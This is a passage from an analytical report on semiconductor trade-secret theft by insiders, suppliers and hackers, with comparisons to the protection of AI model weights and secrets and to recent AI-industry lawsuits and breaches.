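In January 2022 a Taiwanese appeal court replaced the Taichung judgment with a much milder one, summarised in TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022). The court acquitted Rong, cut the prison terms to one year for Ho and six months for Wang, and suspended both. It also reduced UMC's fine to NT$20 million. The court was more lenient mainly because UMC had settled with Micron, which no longer objected to leniency. Since the engineers' sentences depended partly on a deal between two companies, they are a poor measure of the harm the theft did.

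Judge Maxine Chesney tried Jinhua in San Francisco without a jury and acquitted it of every charge in late February 2024. Prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) adds that she ruled orally and that her one-page order did not discuss her reasons, so it is unclear which part of the case failed. One likely weakness is that most of the conduct UMC admitted took place inside UMC. A company that pays a contractor for technology may not know where the contractor got it, or may deliberately avoid asking. By the time of the verdict, Micron had settled with Jinhua as well.

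### Samsung's engineers and CXMT

South Korean prosecutors allege that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, ran a similar operation without an intermediary like UMC. In December 2025 they charged ten people, including a former Samsung executive, and held five of them in custody. Diep Anh (2025), in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, reports that the charges rest on South Korea's trade secret law and a separate law protecting industrial technology.

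The researcher who allegedly copied Samsung's recipe by hand was leaving to join CXMT. According to the radio station 96.3 Jack FM, prosecutors say his notes also covered ways to improve yield, and that the recipients later used them to reconstruct the process. Samsung was then the only company mass-producing DRAM of this generation. TechSpot's *Ten former Samsung employees charged over DRAM technology* reports that the defendants allegedly worked through shell companies and often moved offices to hide what they were doing.

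If the prosecutors are right, CXMT got both Samsung's recipe and a team of its former engineers, who could fill gaps in the notes from memory and recognise mistakes in them. In *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*, Chen and Hsiao describe an earlier indictment of three former Samsung employees who had taken important research posts at CXMT. Prosecutors estimated this leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won ($3.56 billion) in revenue in 2024 alone. That figure presumably assumes CXMT would not have won those sales with its own technology, which is hard to know.

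### ASML's case against XTAL

ASML sells computational lithography software, which adjusts a chip's pattern in advance to compensate for distortions during printing. In 2014 former ASML employees set up XTAL in California under a Chinese parent company, Dongfang Jingyuan Electronics. XTAL's recruits brought ASML software with them. eeNews Europe's *ASML wins punitive damages in Chinese IP theft case* dates the theft to 2015 and reports that six former ASML employees took part.

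According to Winston & Strawn's *California Jury Awards More Than $220 Million in Trade Secret Theft Case* (2018), ASML's complaint alleged that XTAL had persuaded several ASML employees to work for it while still at ASML and to copy secrets onto hard drives. This is more dangerous than ordinary poaching because current employees can get whatever the rival finds it needs, not just what they remember or have already taken.

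After ASML sued, the court ordered XTAL to hand over computers and source code for inspection, which contained evidence of ASML's information. According to an account on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, ASML accused one engineer of taking all two million lines of source code for an important product and sharing parts of it with XTAL and Dongfang staff. ASML's lead lawyer told the court it was "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government".

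The jury found XTAL liable for stealing trade secrets and for inducing ASML's employees to break their contracts and their duty of loyalty, and found that it had acted maliciously on every count. In November 2018 the jury awarded ASML $223 million, plus $1.2 million for investigating the theft. The final judgment of May 2019 came to $845 million and included an injunction. ASML (2019) explained that the sum mainly reflected the research and development costs XTAL had saved.

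ASML never expected to collect the damages, because XTAL had filed for bankruptcy a month after the verdict. ASML received XTAL's intellectual property instead. This presumably ended XTAL as a competitor in the United States, but Dongfang continued operating in Beijing under a man named Yu, who was wanted in California for allegedly stealing ASML's secrets. Damages are a weak deterrent against a start-up whose owners and engineers can continue the business in another country.

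### Waiting periods and court orders

The usual defence against poaching is a non-compete clause, in which employees agree not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. It has an advantage over a confidentiality agreement because an employer can find out where former employees work far more easily than what they tell their new colleagues. Some employers also pay departing employees to wait, who may stay on the payroll without working, or receive compensation or withheld shares later, as Liang did.

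Liang's case shows how this can fail. TSMC paid him to wait but believed he was already training Samsung's engineers during that time, and it had no quick way to check. The wait was also short compared with the useful life of a process recipe, but courts are reluctant to keep someone out of his profession for more than a year or two. Taiwanese courts treat non-competes as exceptional and may refuse to enforce one that lasts too long, covers too wide an area or pays too little, according to a Taipei lawyer's SHRM article, *Taiwan Trade Secret Protection Beyond Noncompete Clauses*.

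A former employer can instead seek an injunction under trade secret law. In Taiwan, it can do so without a valid non-compete, and the injunction can outlast one, but the employer must show that someone has misused its secrets or that there is a real risk of misuse. These injunctions are often narrower than the one against Liang. A judge may bar an engineer from working on one technology or production node but let him do other work for the same company. Such an order burdens the engineer less, but it is difficult to enforce because the former employer cannot see which meetings he attends.

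South Korea and Taiwan have added restrictions meant to protect national interests as well as companies. Under a South Korean law in force since 2022, companies with designated strategic technologies can sign contracts with key specialists that limit moves to foreign competitors. Courts there also enforce ordinary non-competes. In early 2024 a Seoul court barred a former SK Hynix researcher from working for Micron, but the two-year non-compete had less than five months left. In 2022 Taiwan created a specific offence of stealing core technologies for China or another foreign power, and it requires people who work on such technologies with government money to get permission before travelling to China. These laws raise the risk for an engineer considering an offer, but they did not stop CXMT from hiring Samsung's engineers.

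In the latest case, TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen on 25 November 2025, after he retired and became an executive vice president at the American company Intel. Lo had won one of the two promotions for which TSMC passed over Liang in 2006, and had helped bring its 5, 3 and 2-nanometre processes into mass production. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025) reports that the suit relies on a non-compete agreement and that TSMC thinks it highly likely that he passed on secrets. TSMC says that before retiring he looked at confidential information about its 2-nanometre process and a later one, A14. Intel denied the accusations and pointed to its strict controls on intellectual property, according to TechNode's *TSMC ex-executive accused of leaking trade secrets after joining Intel* (2025).

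DIGITIMES (2026) reported that Taiwan's justice ministry proposed stricter national security legislation in March 2026 in response to Lo's case. By July, the authorities had begun to seize his shares and real estate, and he no longer appeared on the website of ITRI, a state-backed research institute, according to Zafar's *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (2026). News coverage up to then had reported no ruling on whether he took or passed on anything.

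### California and the AI developers

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, voids nearly all non-compete clauses, including, since 2024, those signed in other states. Federal trade secret law also does not let a judge bar someone from a job merely because of what he knows. An AI developer can hold its former researchers to their confidentiality agreements, but it generally cannot make them wait before joining a competitor.

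Waiting periods would probably protect AI developers better than chipmakers, but the main AI employers cannot impose them. A wait of six months or a year would make many algorithmic secrets nearly worthless to the next employer, whereas a chip recipe would lose little of its value. The rule against waiting periods also helps these companies when they hire, and it helps people who want to start new ones. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI.

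Without non-competes, AI developers have turned to trade secret lawsuits. Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the popularity of these claims to fierce competition for engineers and a relative lack of other legal protection for AI technology. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has brought two of the best-known suits.

xAI filed its first suit on 28 August 2025, against Xuechen Li, an engineer who was planning to join OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaching his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, unlawfully accessing computer data and committing fraud. The alleged haul was xAI's "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Five days later a federal court in California issued a temporary restraining order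 against Li and allowed xAI to start gathering evidence early. Li's lawyer conceded that there would be an order, but worried that obeying parts of it could incriminate his client in a possible criminal case. A restraining order is meant to prevent harm while a case proceeds, so it is not a finding that Li stole the code.

In September xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had poached employees and encouraged them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. She also objected that xAI had not alleged that its former employees used any stolen secrets once they were at OpenAI, as quoted in Claims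 Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026).

xAI tried again with a version that focused on Li. On 15 June Lin dismissed that too, this time for good. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

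That last point protects a normal part of hiring, since interviewers need to ask about past work. But a candidate could easily reveal an algorithmic secret of a few sentences during an interview. Lin ruled that xAI had too little evidence, which leaves open the possibility that secrets were disclosed. Plaintiffs rarely have much evidence at that stage, because they normally see the other side's records only if their complaint survives the first challenge. The evidence against UMC included off-network laptops and attempts to hide papers during a search, which an outsider like Micron would have struggled to describe in a complaint.

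Apple is now making a similar but broader accusation. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, for allegedly taking its secrets to help OpenAI develop consumer devices. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August Apple claimed at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level". The dispute is about hardware rather than AI models, but it tests whether a plaintiff can tie a pattern of departures to the hiring company, which xAI could not do.

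OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November. It says 400 people have left Apple to join it and accuses Apple of trying to intimidate others who might follow, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Apple denies the counterclaims and says OpenAI is already under an order to stop using its confidential information. OpenAI also accuses Apple of stealing its trade secrets, saying Apple learned about an unreleased device and other hardware plans by rehiring a former employee who had spent only six months at OpenAI, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports.

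## Theft through suppliers and contractors

A chipmaker has to show parts of its secret process to the companies that build its machines. In etching, for example, the result depends on the gases, pressure, power and timing the machine uses, and on the materials in the wafer. The equipment maker cannot tune the machine without knowing what shape the chipmaker wants and how the test wafers turned out. Its engineers may therefore work with the chipmaker's staff for years before a new process enters mass production, and they return to the fab afterwards to maintain the machines. Suppliers of chemicals or cleaning equipment are in a similar position.

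Chipmakers limit the risk by signing confidentiality agreements with suppliers and telling each one only about its own step. But suppliers have a commercial reason to want more information. A chipmaker typically tests competing machines for a step before choosing one for mass production, and the winning supplier can expect orders for as long as the process runs. A supplier that knew the chipmaker's detailed test results, or its plans for the next node, would have an advantage over the other bidders. The largest equipment makers also sell to several competing chipmakers, so they could use what they learn from one customer to help another.

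### Chen Li-ming's requests

Tokyo Electron is Japan's largest maker of chip equipment and a major supplier to TSMC. Chen Li-ming had worked at TSMC for eight years when he moved to the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, according to 吳 (2026), in *快訊／台積電4內鬼最終局！主謀陳力銘判囚10年...陳韋傑關6年*. Before he took the new job selling machines, he was in a TSMC unit that worked on yield.

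From August 2023 Chen asked former colleagues for confidential information about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then still in development. Domino Theory's *Former TSMC Engineer Gets 10 Years for Chip Secrets Theft* describes how he got it, based on the court's summary of the facts. That August he met an engineer, Wu Ping-chun, in an external meeting room at TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu. Wu opened a file on his work laptop and let Chen photograph it with his phone. In May 2025 Chen did the same at the home of another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, who had logged in to TSMC's network remotely.

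Both engineers used their own laptops and accounts, and no file left the network. Chen's job probably also helped, because a supplier's salesman has ordinary reasons to sit in a meeting room with a TSMC engineer, whereas a visitor from Samsung would have attracted attention. Chen seems to have relied on old friendships rather than money.

A third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, did not have access to the database he wanted to copy from. 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) reports that he borrowed an unwitting colleague's account and password. Between May 2024 and June 2025 he photographed confidential material and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming. Some of it concerned TSMC's 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, the generation after 2 nanometres. This is apparently A14, the process that TSMC says Lo Wei-jen looked at before he left for Intel.

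Prosecutors said that Chen Li-ming wanted Tokyo Electron to use the material to improve its etching machines, so that TSMC would approve them for mass production at 2 nanometres. He also hoped TSMC would use the company's equipment at more steps of the process. Judge Chang Ming-huang accepted that Chen had wanted to help Tokyo Electron compete, but thought his main motive was to "improve his personal work performance", according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026). It is less clear whether the material improved any machine.

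The theft could harm TSMC even though TSMC was the intended buyer of the improved machines. A supplier that knows exactly what its customer needs can bargain harder. Tokyo Electron also sells to TSMC's competitors, and a machine tuned with TSMC's data could carry some of TSMC's know-how into their fabs, though no court found that this happened.

### The complaint and the deleted evidence

TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated them internally and filed a complaint on 8 July 2025, nearly two years after the meeting with Wu. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), investigators acted between 25 and 28 July, and a court then allowed prosecutors to detain Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko. Prosecutors indicted the three men on 27 August.

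By then Chen Li-ming had deleted chat messages, according to a March 2026 detention order from the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, or 智慧財產及商業法院 (2026). When Chen Wei-chieh learned from him about the investigation, he promptly replaced his phone and had his work laptop scrapped. He later admitted copying the secrets and sending them to Chen Li-ming, but denied breaking the National Security Act, which protects technologies Taiwan considers vital. The evidence against him included screenshots of the photographed material, chat messages, and TSMC's account and monitoring records.

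Lu Yi-yin, who worked at Tokyo Electron's subsidiary, deleted image files that Chen Li-ming had made of TSMC's secrets. The files later reappeared, and nobody has explained why. Lu then told her employer, which informed the investigators, according to *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026).

Investigators also found TSMC material still in the subsidiary's cloud storage. Prosecutors classed it as manufacturing technology for nodes of 14 nanometres and below, a broad legal category that includes the much newer 14-angstrom process. In January 2026 they filed further charges against Chen Li-ming and the subsidiary, and charged Chen Wei-chieh and Lu for the first time.

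Prosecutors probably learned of the most sensitive leak partly because a deletion failed and the supplier reported it. This assumes that the restored files were the same as the material in cloud storage, which seems likely but is not certain. TSMC's original complaint led to the arrest of the two engineers who had used their own accounts. The one who had borrowed a password was not in custody until January. His method may have delayed his discovery, since the database log would initially have pointed to his colleague.

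### Sentences and payments

The court gave its verdict on 27 April 2026. The table shows the sentences and the position after the Supreme Court ruled on 30 July.

| Defendant | Position | Sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Formerly TSMC, then Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years | Final; appeal rejected |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | 6 years | Final; appeal rejected |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years | Final; no appeal |
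| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years | Final; no appeal |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee | 10 months, suspended for three years | Appeal pending on 30 July |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Supplier | NT$150 million fine, suspended for three years | Final; no appeal |

Prosecutors originally asked for 14 years for Chen Li-ming, nine for Wu and seven for Ko. The court was lenient towards Ko because he helped establish the facts. It said Chen Wei-chieh's sentence was longer because the 14-angstrom process is important to TSMC's lead. Lu also had to pay NT$1 million to the treasury and attend six classes on the law.

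The court fined the company NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but suspended the fine because the company had settled with TSMC, as 吳 explains. The suspension was conditional on the company paying NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. WOKV reports the NT$150 million as a single fine, while ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026) divides the same amount into NT$100 million payable to TSMC and a separate fine of NT$50 million.

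TaiwanPlus' *Tokyo Electron Taiwan Won't Appeal TSMC Trade Secrets Ruling* reported that the company chose not to appeal. Prosecutors did not appeal either. The fine was larger than the NT$120 million they had sought in December, before they added the cloud storage charges, but it was still small for the company. Tokyo Electron had already said that the case had not affected its financial results, according to the Taipei Times. The settlement and the prospect of losing TSMC's trust probably mattered more to it than the fine.

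### How far the supplier was responsible

Prosecutors charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary because it had not supervised Chen adequately or done enough to prevent the offence. The court agreed that the company had "failed to properly fulfil its corporate social responsibility in supervising its employees". Prosecutors did not have to show that Tokyo Electron's managers ordered the theft.

Tokyo Electron dismissed Chen in 2025. After the verdict it promised to improve how it manages information, but stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found any organisational involvement. It also said that the ruling did not identify "any external leakage of the relevant confidential information", as quoted in Adnkronos' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft* (2026). TSMC took a similar position during the investigation, saying that the subsidiary was not a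 competitor and that nobody had disclosed the secrets to a third party.

These statements are compatible with the verdict, but "external" in them means only outside Tokyo Electron. Once the secrets had left TSMC for the supplier's cloud storage, TSMC could no longer control who opened them. It had to rely on the supplier's security and on what the supplier told it. The same is true when a chipmaker shares secrets willingly, except that it can choose which ones to share.

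The company's incentives may still have contributed to the theft, even though the company itself was not involved. Success in Chen's job meant selling more machines to TSMC, and he stole information that would help him do that. A supplier that rewards salespeople for winning contracts, and hires them partly for their contacts at the customer, should probably expect some of them to ask those contacts for confidential information.

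### Samsung's and SK Hynix's suppliers

South Korean technology has also leaked to China through suppliers. Semes, which is owned by Samsung and supplies it with equipment, developed a machine that cleans wafers with supercritical carbon dioxide. This has properties of both a liquid and a gas, and it can dry a wafer without the surface tension that makes tiny structures collapse. In January 2023 prosecutors in Suwon charged a former Semes researcher, who had left to start his own company, and several others with passing drawings of the machine to China. Prosecutors said the researcher got the drawings from the head of a firm that supplied Semes.

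The other case involved a company that supplied SK Hynix and also had customers in China. Its vice president passed on know-how about high-k metal gates, which SK Hynix had shared with the supplier during joint work. A transistor's gate switches it on and off, and this design reduces the current that leaks through the gate. The supplier's staff also obtained cleaning technology from Semes with the help of former Semes employees. South Korean courts sentenced the vice president to 18 months in prison and fined the company.

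SK Hynix had given its supplier the transistor technology for a legitimate purpose, and the supplier's offence was passing it on. A chipmaker's own monitoring is of little use against this kind of leak because the copying takes place on someone else's computers. Samsung faced a similar problem with the drawings, which were held by a firm it may not have dealt with directly.

### Outside companies that work for AI developers

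AI developers also share weights and secrets with outsiders, but they tend to share each with different companies. Weights go mainly to cloud providers. Anthropic, for example, offers its models through Amazon and Google as well as directly, and OpenAI has long relied on Microsoft's data centres. A provider that runs a model has the weights on its machines, even if encryption and contracts limit what its staff can do with them. A government or large company that wants to run a model on its own hardware may also need a copy.

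Chip vendors do not normally need the weights, but their engineers who help a developer use the chips efficiently may learn about the model's architecture and how the developer divides training among thousands of processors. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can usually send questions to the model over a network, although some tests require deeper access. They may learn what an unreleased model can do even without access to the weights.

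Data contractors may be the companies most like Tokyo Electron, since one contractor often serves several competing developers at once, just as an equipment maker serves several chipmakers. They recruit large numbers of people, many of them freelancers, to write and grade training examples. The instructions these workers receive show what a developer is trying to teach its model and where the model is weak. A rival would learn something from them about the developer's training methods, though far less than from its code.

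Data contractors have already leaked such material. In June 2025 journalists at Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest, had kept confidential project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Scale had chosen this setting to make it easier to share the documents with its workers. In spring 2026 another contractor, Mercor, confirmed a security breach that began with compromised open-source software, and Meta suspended its work with the company.

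In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, its web analytics provider, and taken the names and email addresses of some business customers and developers. The breach did not expose weights or the contents of conversations. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorised people had used a vendor's systems to access Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted to selected organisations. Using a model is much less valuable than having its weights, because the developer can cut off access once it finds out.

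The clearest leaks of weights through outsiders involved people whom the developer had trusted with a copy. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models on application, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed version of one of its models. Mistral's chief executive said it was an old model and that the leaked copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help a developer trace a copy to a customer, but Mistral could not recall the file once other people had downloaded it.

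## Theft by hacking

Employees and suppliers steal by misusing access that a company gave them, while hackers must first gain access. In the chip cases, hackers usually obtained, or tried to obtain, an employee's password so they could log in as that person. Some hackers get in through a vendor whose systems connect to the company's.

The first computer that the hackers reach rarely contains what they want, so they search the network for more passwords, ideally an administrator's, which may open nearly every machine. They also set up a hidden way to get back in case someone changes the first password. When they find useful files, they compress them and upload them to an ordinary cloud storage service. Employees often use the same services for work, so the upload attracts little attention. If nobody notices, the hackers come back later for newer files.

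When hackers use an employee's real account, their activity looks much like that employee's. The TSMC engineer who borrowed a colleague's password caused the same confusion from inside the company.

### Chimera in Taiwan

In 2018 and 2019 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft investigated attacks on chip companies in the Hsinchu Science Park, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry. Its *Chimera APT Threat Report* attributes the attacks to one group, which CyCraft named Chimera. The group wanted chip designs, other technical documents, source code and software development kits, which customers use to write programs for a chip.

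CyCraft's researchers investigated at least three companies. After publishing their findings, they heard from others and raised the total to more than seven, according to *Operation Chimera*, slides by Chen, Lin and Jiang for a later talk. The slides call these companies "targeted" in one place and "compromised" in another, so Chimera may not have broken into all of them.

CyCraft describes two victims in detail. The first was already paying CyCraft to monitor its computers. In December 2019, hackers logged in through the victim's remote-access system with a valid password that CyCraft thinks came from an earlier data breach. They reached 15 computers and six user accounts in two days. CyCraft's *Taiwan High-Tech Ecosystem Targeted by Foreign APT Group* explains that the company detected the hackers early but let them continue for a while to study their methods.

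The second company had no such monitoring, and the hackers were in its network for more than a year. (CyCraft has published three different sets of dates for the intrusion, all between August 2018 and December 2019.) The hackers returned about once a quarter to collect new data. The names of the stolen files and folders suggest that they took product plans, chip settings, and backups of an employee's work. According to Chen and colleagues, the intrusion was discovered after the company linked its network to a business partner's and the partner noticed strange activity coming from it. In its written report, CyCraft instead credits the discovery to the victim, which was upgrading its network at the time.

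CyCraft sells monitoring, so it has a commercial reason to stress the contrast between the two companies. But at least one other chipmaker, like the second company, failed to detect hackers for more than a year.

### Two years inside NXP

The Dutch company NXP makes chips for products including cars and contactless cards. In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC revealed that Chinese hackers had been in NXP's network from October 2017 until early 2020. Techzine's *What made NXP so valuable to Chinese hackers?* summarises NRC's findings: the hackers used login details leaked from sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook, and got past NXP's two-step verification. They then looked for chip designs and employees' emails, and returned every few weeks for more.

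NXP learned of the hackers through an investigation into another attack. In September 2019, hackers got into the reservation systems of Transavia, a Dutch airline. Fox-IT, the security firm investigating that attack, noticed connections from NXP's IP addresses, according to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*. Presumably the hackers were using NXP's network as a base for attacking the airline. If they had not attacked the airline, they might have stayed in NXP's network longer.

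Transavia announced its breach at the time, but NXP said very little about its own. In the risk section of its annual report for 2020, NXP said that it had become aware of "a compromise of certain of our systems" that January, and that this had caused no material damage. It did not identify the hackers or say what they took. NXP later confirmed that they had stolen intellectual property, according to Shilov's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*, but it is still not publicly known which designs they took.

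NXP's statement about damage is weak evidence that the loss was small. In an annual report, "material" means large enough to matter to investors. A stolen design might not help a competitor until years later, and NXP could hardly tell whether it had lost sales because of the theft or because of ordinary competition.

### Lapsus$ and Nvidia

Nvidia, which designs the GPUs used to train many AI models, discovered an intrusion on 23 February 2022. It said the attackers had taken employees' login details and some proprietary information and were leaking it online, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach, proprietary data leaked online* (2022). A group called Lapsus$ claimed to have about a terabyte of data, including details of future products. Nvidia did not confirm the amount in its statement.

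Lapsus$ wanted Nvidia to remove a feature that slowed its graphics cards when people used them to mine cryptocurrency. The group also claimed that someone acting for Nvidia had broken into the group's system and infected it with ransomware, but that it had a backup of the stolen data. Nvidia did not comment on the claim. Whether or not it is true, a victim of data theft can rarely be sure of destroying every copy.

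In August 2023 a British jury found that two teenagers from Lapsus$ had hacked Nvidia, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ Hacker Put in Secure Hospital by UK Judge* (2023). One of them, Arion Kurtaj, was unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts. In December the court sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely and gave the other, a 17-year-old, a youth rehabilitation order. The City of London Police said Kurtaj had continued hacking while on bail.

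The Lapsus$ theft is probably the most worrying of the chip thefts for someone guarding model weights. The group claimed to have taken a terabyte of data, which is far more than Ding took from Google and not far from the size of a frontier model. If the claim is true, a group that included teenagers and had no known government support moved all of that out of a leading chip company. A cap on how fast data can leave the network is meant to prevent thefts of this size.

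### The phishing emails of 2025

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get someone's password or infect their computer. *Phish and Chips*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes three groups that sent phishing emails to people in or around Taiwan's chip industry between March and June 2025. One group posed as a graduate student looking for a job and wrote to recruiters from hacked Taiwanese university accounts. Recruiters open job applications from strangers as part of their work, so it is hard to prevent this kind of attack by training them to be suspicious.

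A second group pretended to be an investment firm and approached analysts at large investment banks who covered Taiwanese chip companies. These analysts might know about the companies' finances and plans, but they would not have process recipes. The third group sent fake security warnings to employees of a chip company that it had already targeted in November 2024.

The second group infected some computers, looked around them and installed further software on those that seemed interesting, but Proofpoint did not report that any of the groups stole chip secrets. Proofpoint had seen only sporadic attacks on chip companies in previous years, so the report is evidence of growing interest in the industry. It noted that many established Chinese groups had moved from phishing to other ways of getting in, so its count probably leaves out some of the most capable attackers.

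### Who was responsible

Attributing a hack involves judging, at a minimum, whether the same people carried out several attacks and who they worked for. The evidence is usually better for the first judgement.

| Intrusion | Who is blamed | Main evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese chip companies, 2018–2019 | Chimera, thought to be based in China | Tools, language, working hours | Fairly firm on a single group; weaker on China; weakest on a government's role |
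| NXP, 2017–2020 | Chimera | Link to the Transavia attack; similar tools and methods | Fairly firm on the group; a Chinese government role is only suspected |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Lapsus$ | The group's own claims; a jury's findings | Firm |
| Phishing in Taiwan, 2025 | Three groups that Proofpoint calls Chinese state-sponsored | Targets, tools and servers | Plausible, but one company's assessment |

The case against China in the Taiwanese attacks is circumstantial. CyCraft found simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan. The hackers worked from roughly 8:30 in the morning to 8:30 in the evening, with a lunch break, in a time zone that China and Taiwan share. They used Winnti, a program that researchers associate with Chinese hackers. In its original report, CyCraft only suspected a Chinese group and suggested that competitors, or possibly a country, had motivated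 the attacks. It later called the group China-based without qualification.

In January 2021 Fox-IT and its parent company, NCC Group, described intrusions at European chip and aviation companies. The two firms had "moderate confidence" that one group was responsible, according to Security Magazine's *Threat group abuses cloud services, targets semiconductor companies, airline industry*. Dark Reading's *'Chimera' Threat Group Abuses Microsoft & Google Cloud Services* (2021) reports that this group had gone undetected in a network for up to three years.

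CyCraft compared these intrusions with its own cases and concluded with high confidence that the group was Chimera. CyCraft's *Threat Attribution* relies mainly on the fact that 42 of the 67 techniques it listed were identical. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of them, such as logging in with valid accounts, are common among hackers. CyCraft also acknowledges that Chinese groups share tools. Better evidence is that both sets of attackers used identical copies of an unusual program for uploading stolen files to the cloud.

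None of this shows who ordered the theft from NXP or who received the designs. *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), an entry in the cyber operations database of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, lists China as the suspected state sponsor and the victim government's reaction as unknown.

Proofpoint was more confident that a state was involved than it was about the groups' identities. It gave all three groups provisional names because it had not tracked them for long. The group posing as a job applicant used a program that Proofpoint had previously seen only from an established Chinese group, but other parts of the attack differed, so Proofpoint treated the two as separate groups.

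### Hackers and insiders compared

Hacking and insider theft can last about equally long. The hackers at NXP had access for over two years, while Ding uploaded files from Google for about 11 months and Chen Li-ming obtained photographs from TSMC for nearly two years. The hackers could probably reach more in that time, because a hacker with an administrator's password can look almost anywhere, not just at what an engineer's job requires or his friends will show him.

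Hackers face a much lower risk of punishment than insiders. Many of the insiders went to prison, but of the four hacking campaigns, only the attack on Nvidia is publicly known to have led to a trial. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the insider cases became known through the courts, while security companies and journalists uncovered most of the hacking. But hackers are also harder to arrest. Police can arrest an engineer who lives near his employer, whereas a hacker may never enter the victim's country, and his own government may not want to extradite him.

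Victims of hacking also tend to know less about what they lost than victims of insider theft. Google could list Ding's uploads once it searched the records for his account. An investigator who finds hackers after two years has to work out which accounts they used, and the old records may no longer exist. CyCraft could name some of the files stolen from the second victim it investigated, but only because traces of the commands used to compress them had survived. Nvidia's case was unusual because the thieves published some of what they took. Insiders can also leave gaps in the record, especially if they photograph a screen.

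### Known intrusions at AI developers

The best-known intrusion at a frontier AI developer happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems and taken details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

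OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was, it believed, a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The first reason overlooks the value of the discussions, since an employee forum is a likely place to find algorithmic secrets. The public does not know how much this hacker learned.

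Other large AI developers have also lost secrets to hackers. Google said in January 2010 that it had lost some of its intellectual property in an attack originating in China. In March 2024 Microsoft, which hosted OpenAI's models, said that Russian state hackers had accessed some of its source code. Microsoft did not report losing any models.

The breaches that developers confirmed in 2025 and 2026 include the theft of OpenAI customers' details from Mixpanel, an analytics vendor that OpenAI used. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chats and secret keys open to anyone on the internet. No theft from it is known, but a hacker could have found it as Wiz did.

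By early December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly confirmed that hackers had stolen an unreleased model's weights from its systems. Hackers have taken weights from a smaller company, NovelAI, which offers AI writing and image tools. In October 2022 someone broke into its code repositories, and its image models soon circulated online.

The lack of a confirmed case at a frontier developer is some evidence that no group like Lapsus$ has succeeded, because such a group would probably have boasted about it or demanded a ransom. It is much weaker evidence that spies have not succeeded, because they would keep quiet, and the developer might not know or might choose not to say. Newspapers revealed the theft of chip designs from NXP nearly four years after the company discovered the intrusion, and the breach of the OpenAI forum more than a year after it happened.

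### How AI has changed the attackers

The chip intrusions required a lot of human labour. Chimera seems to have worked office hours, plus overtime on some Saturdays. Proofpoint noticed typos in the commands used by the group that posed as an investment firm, which suggests that people were entering the commands by hand.

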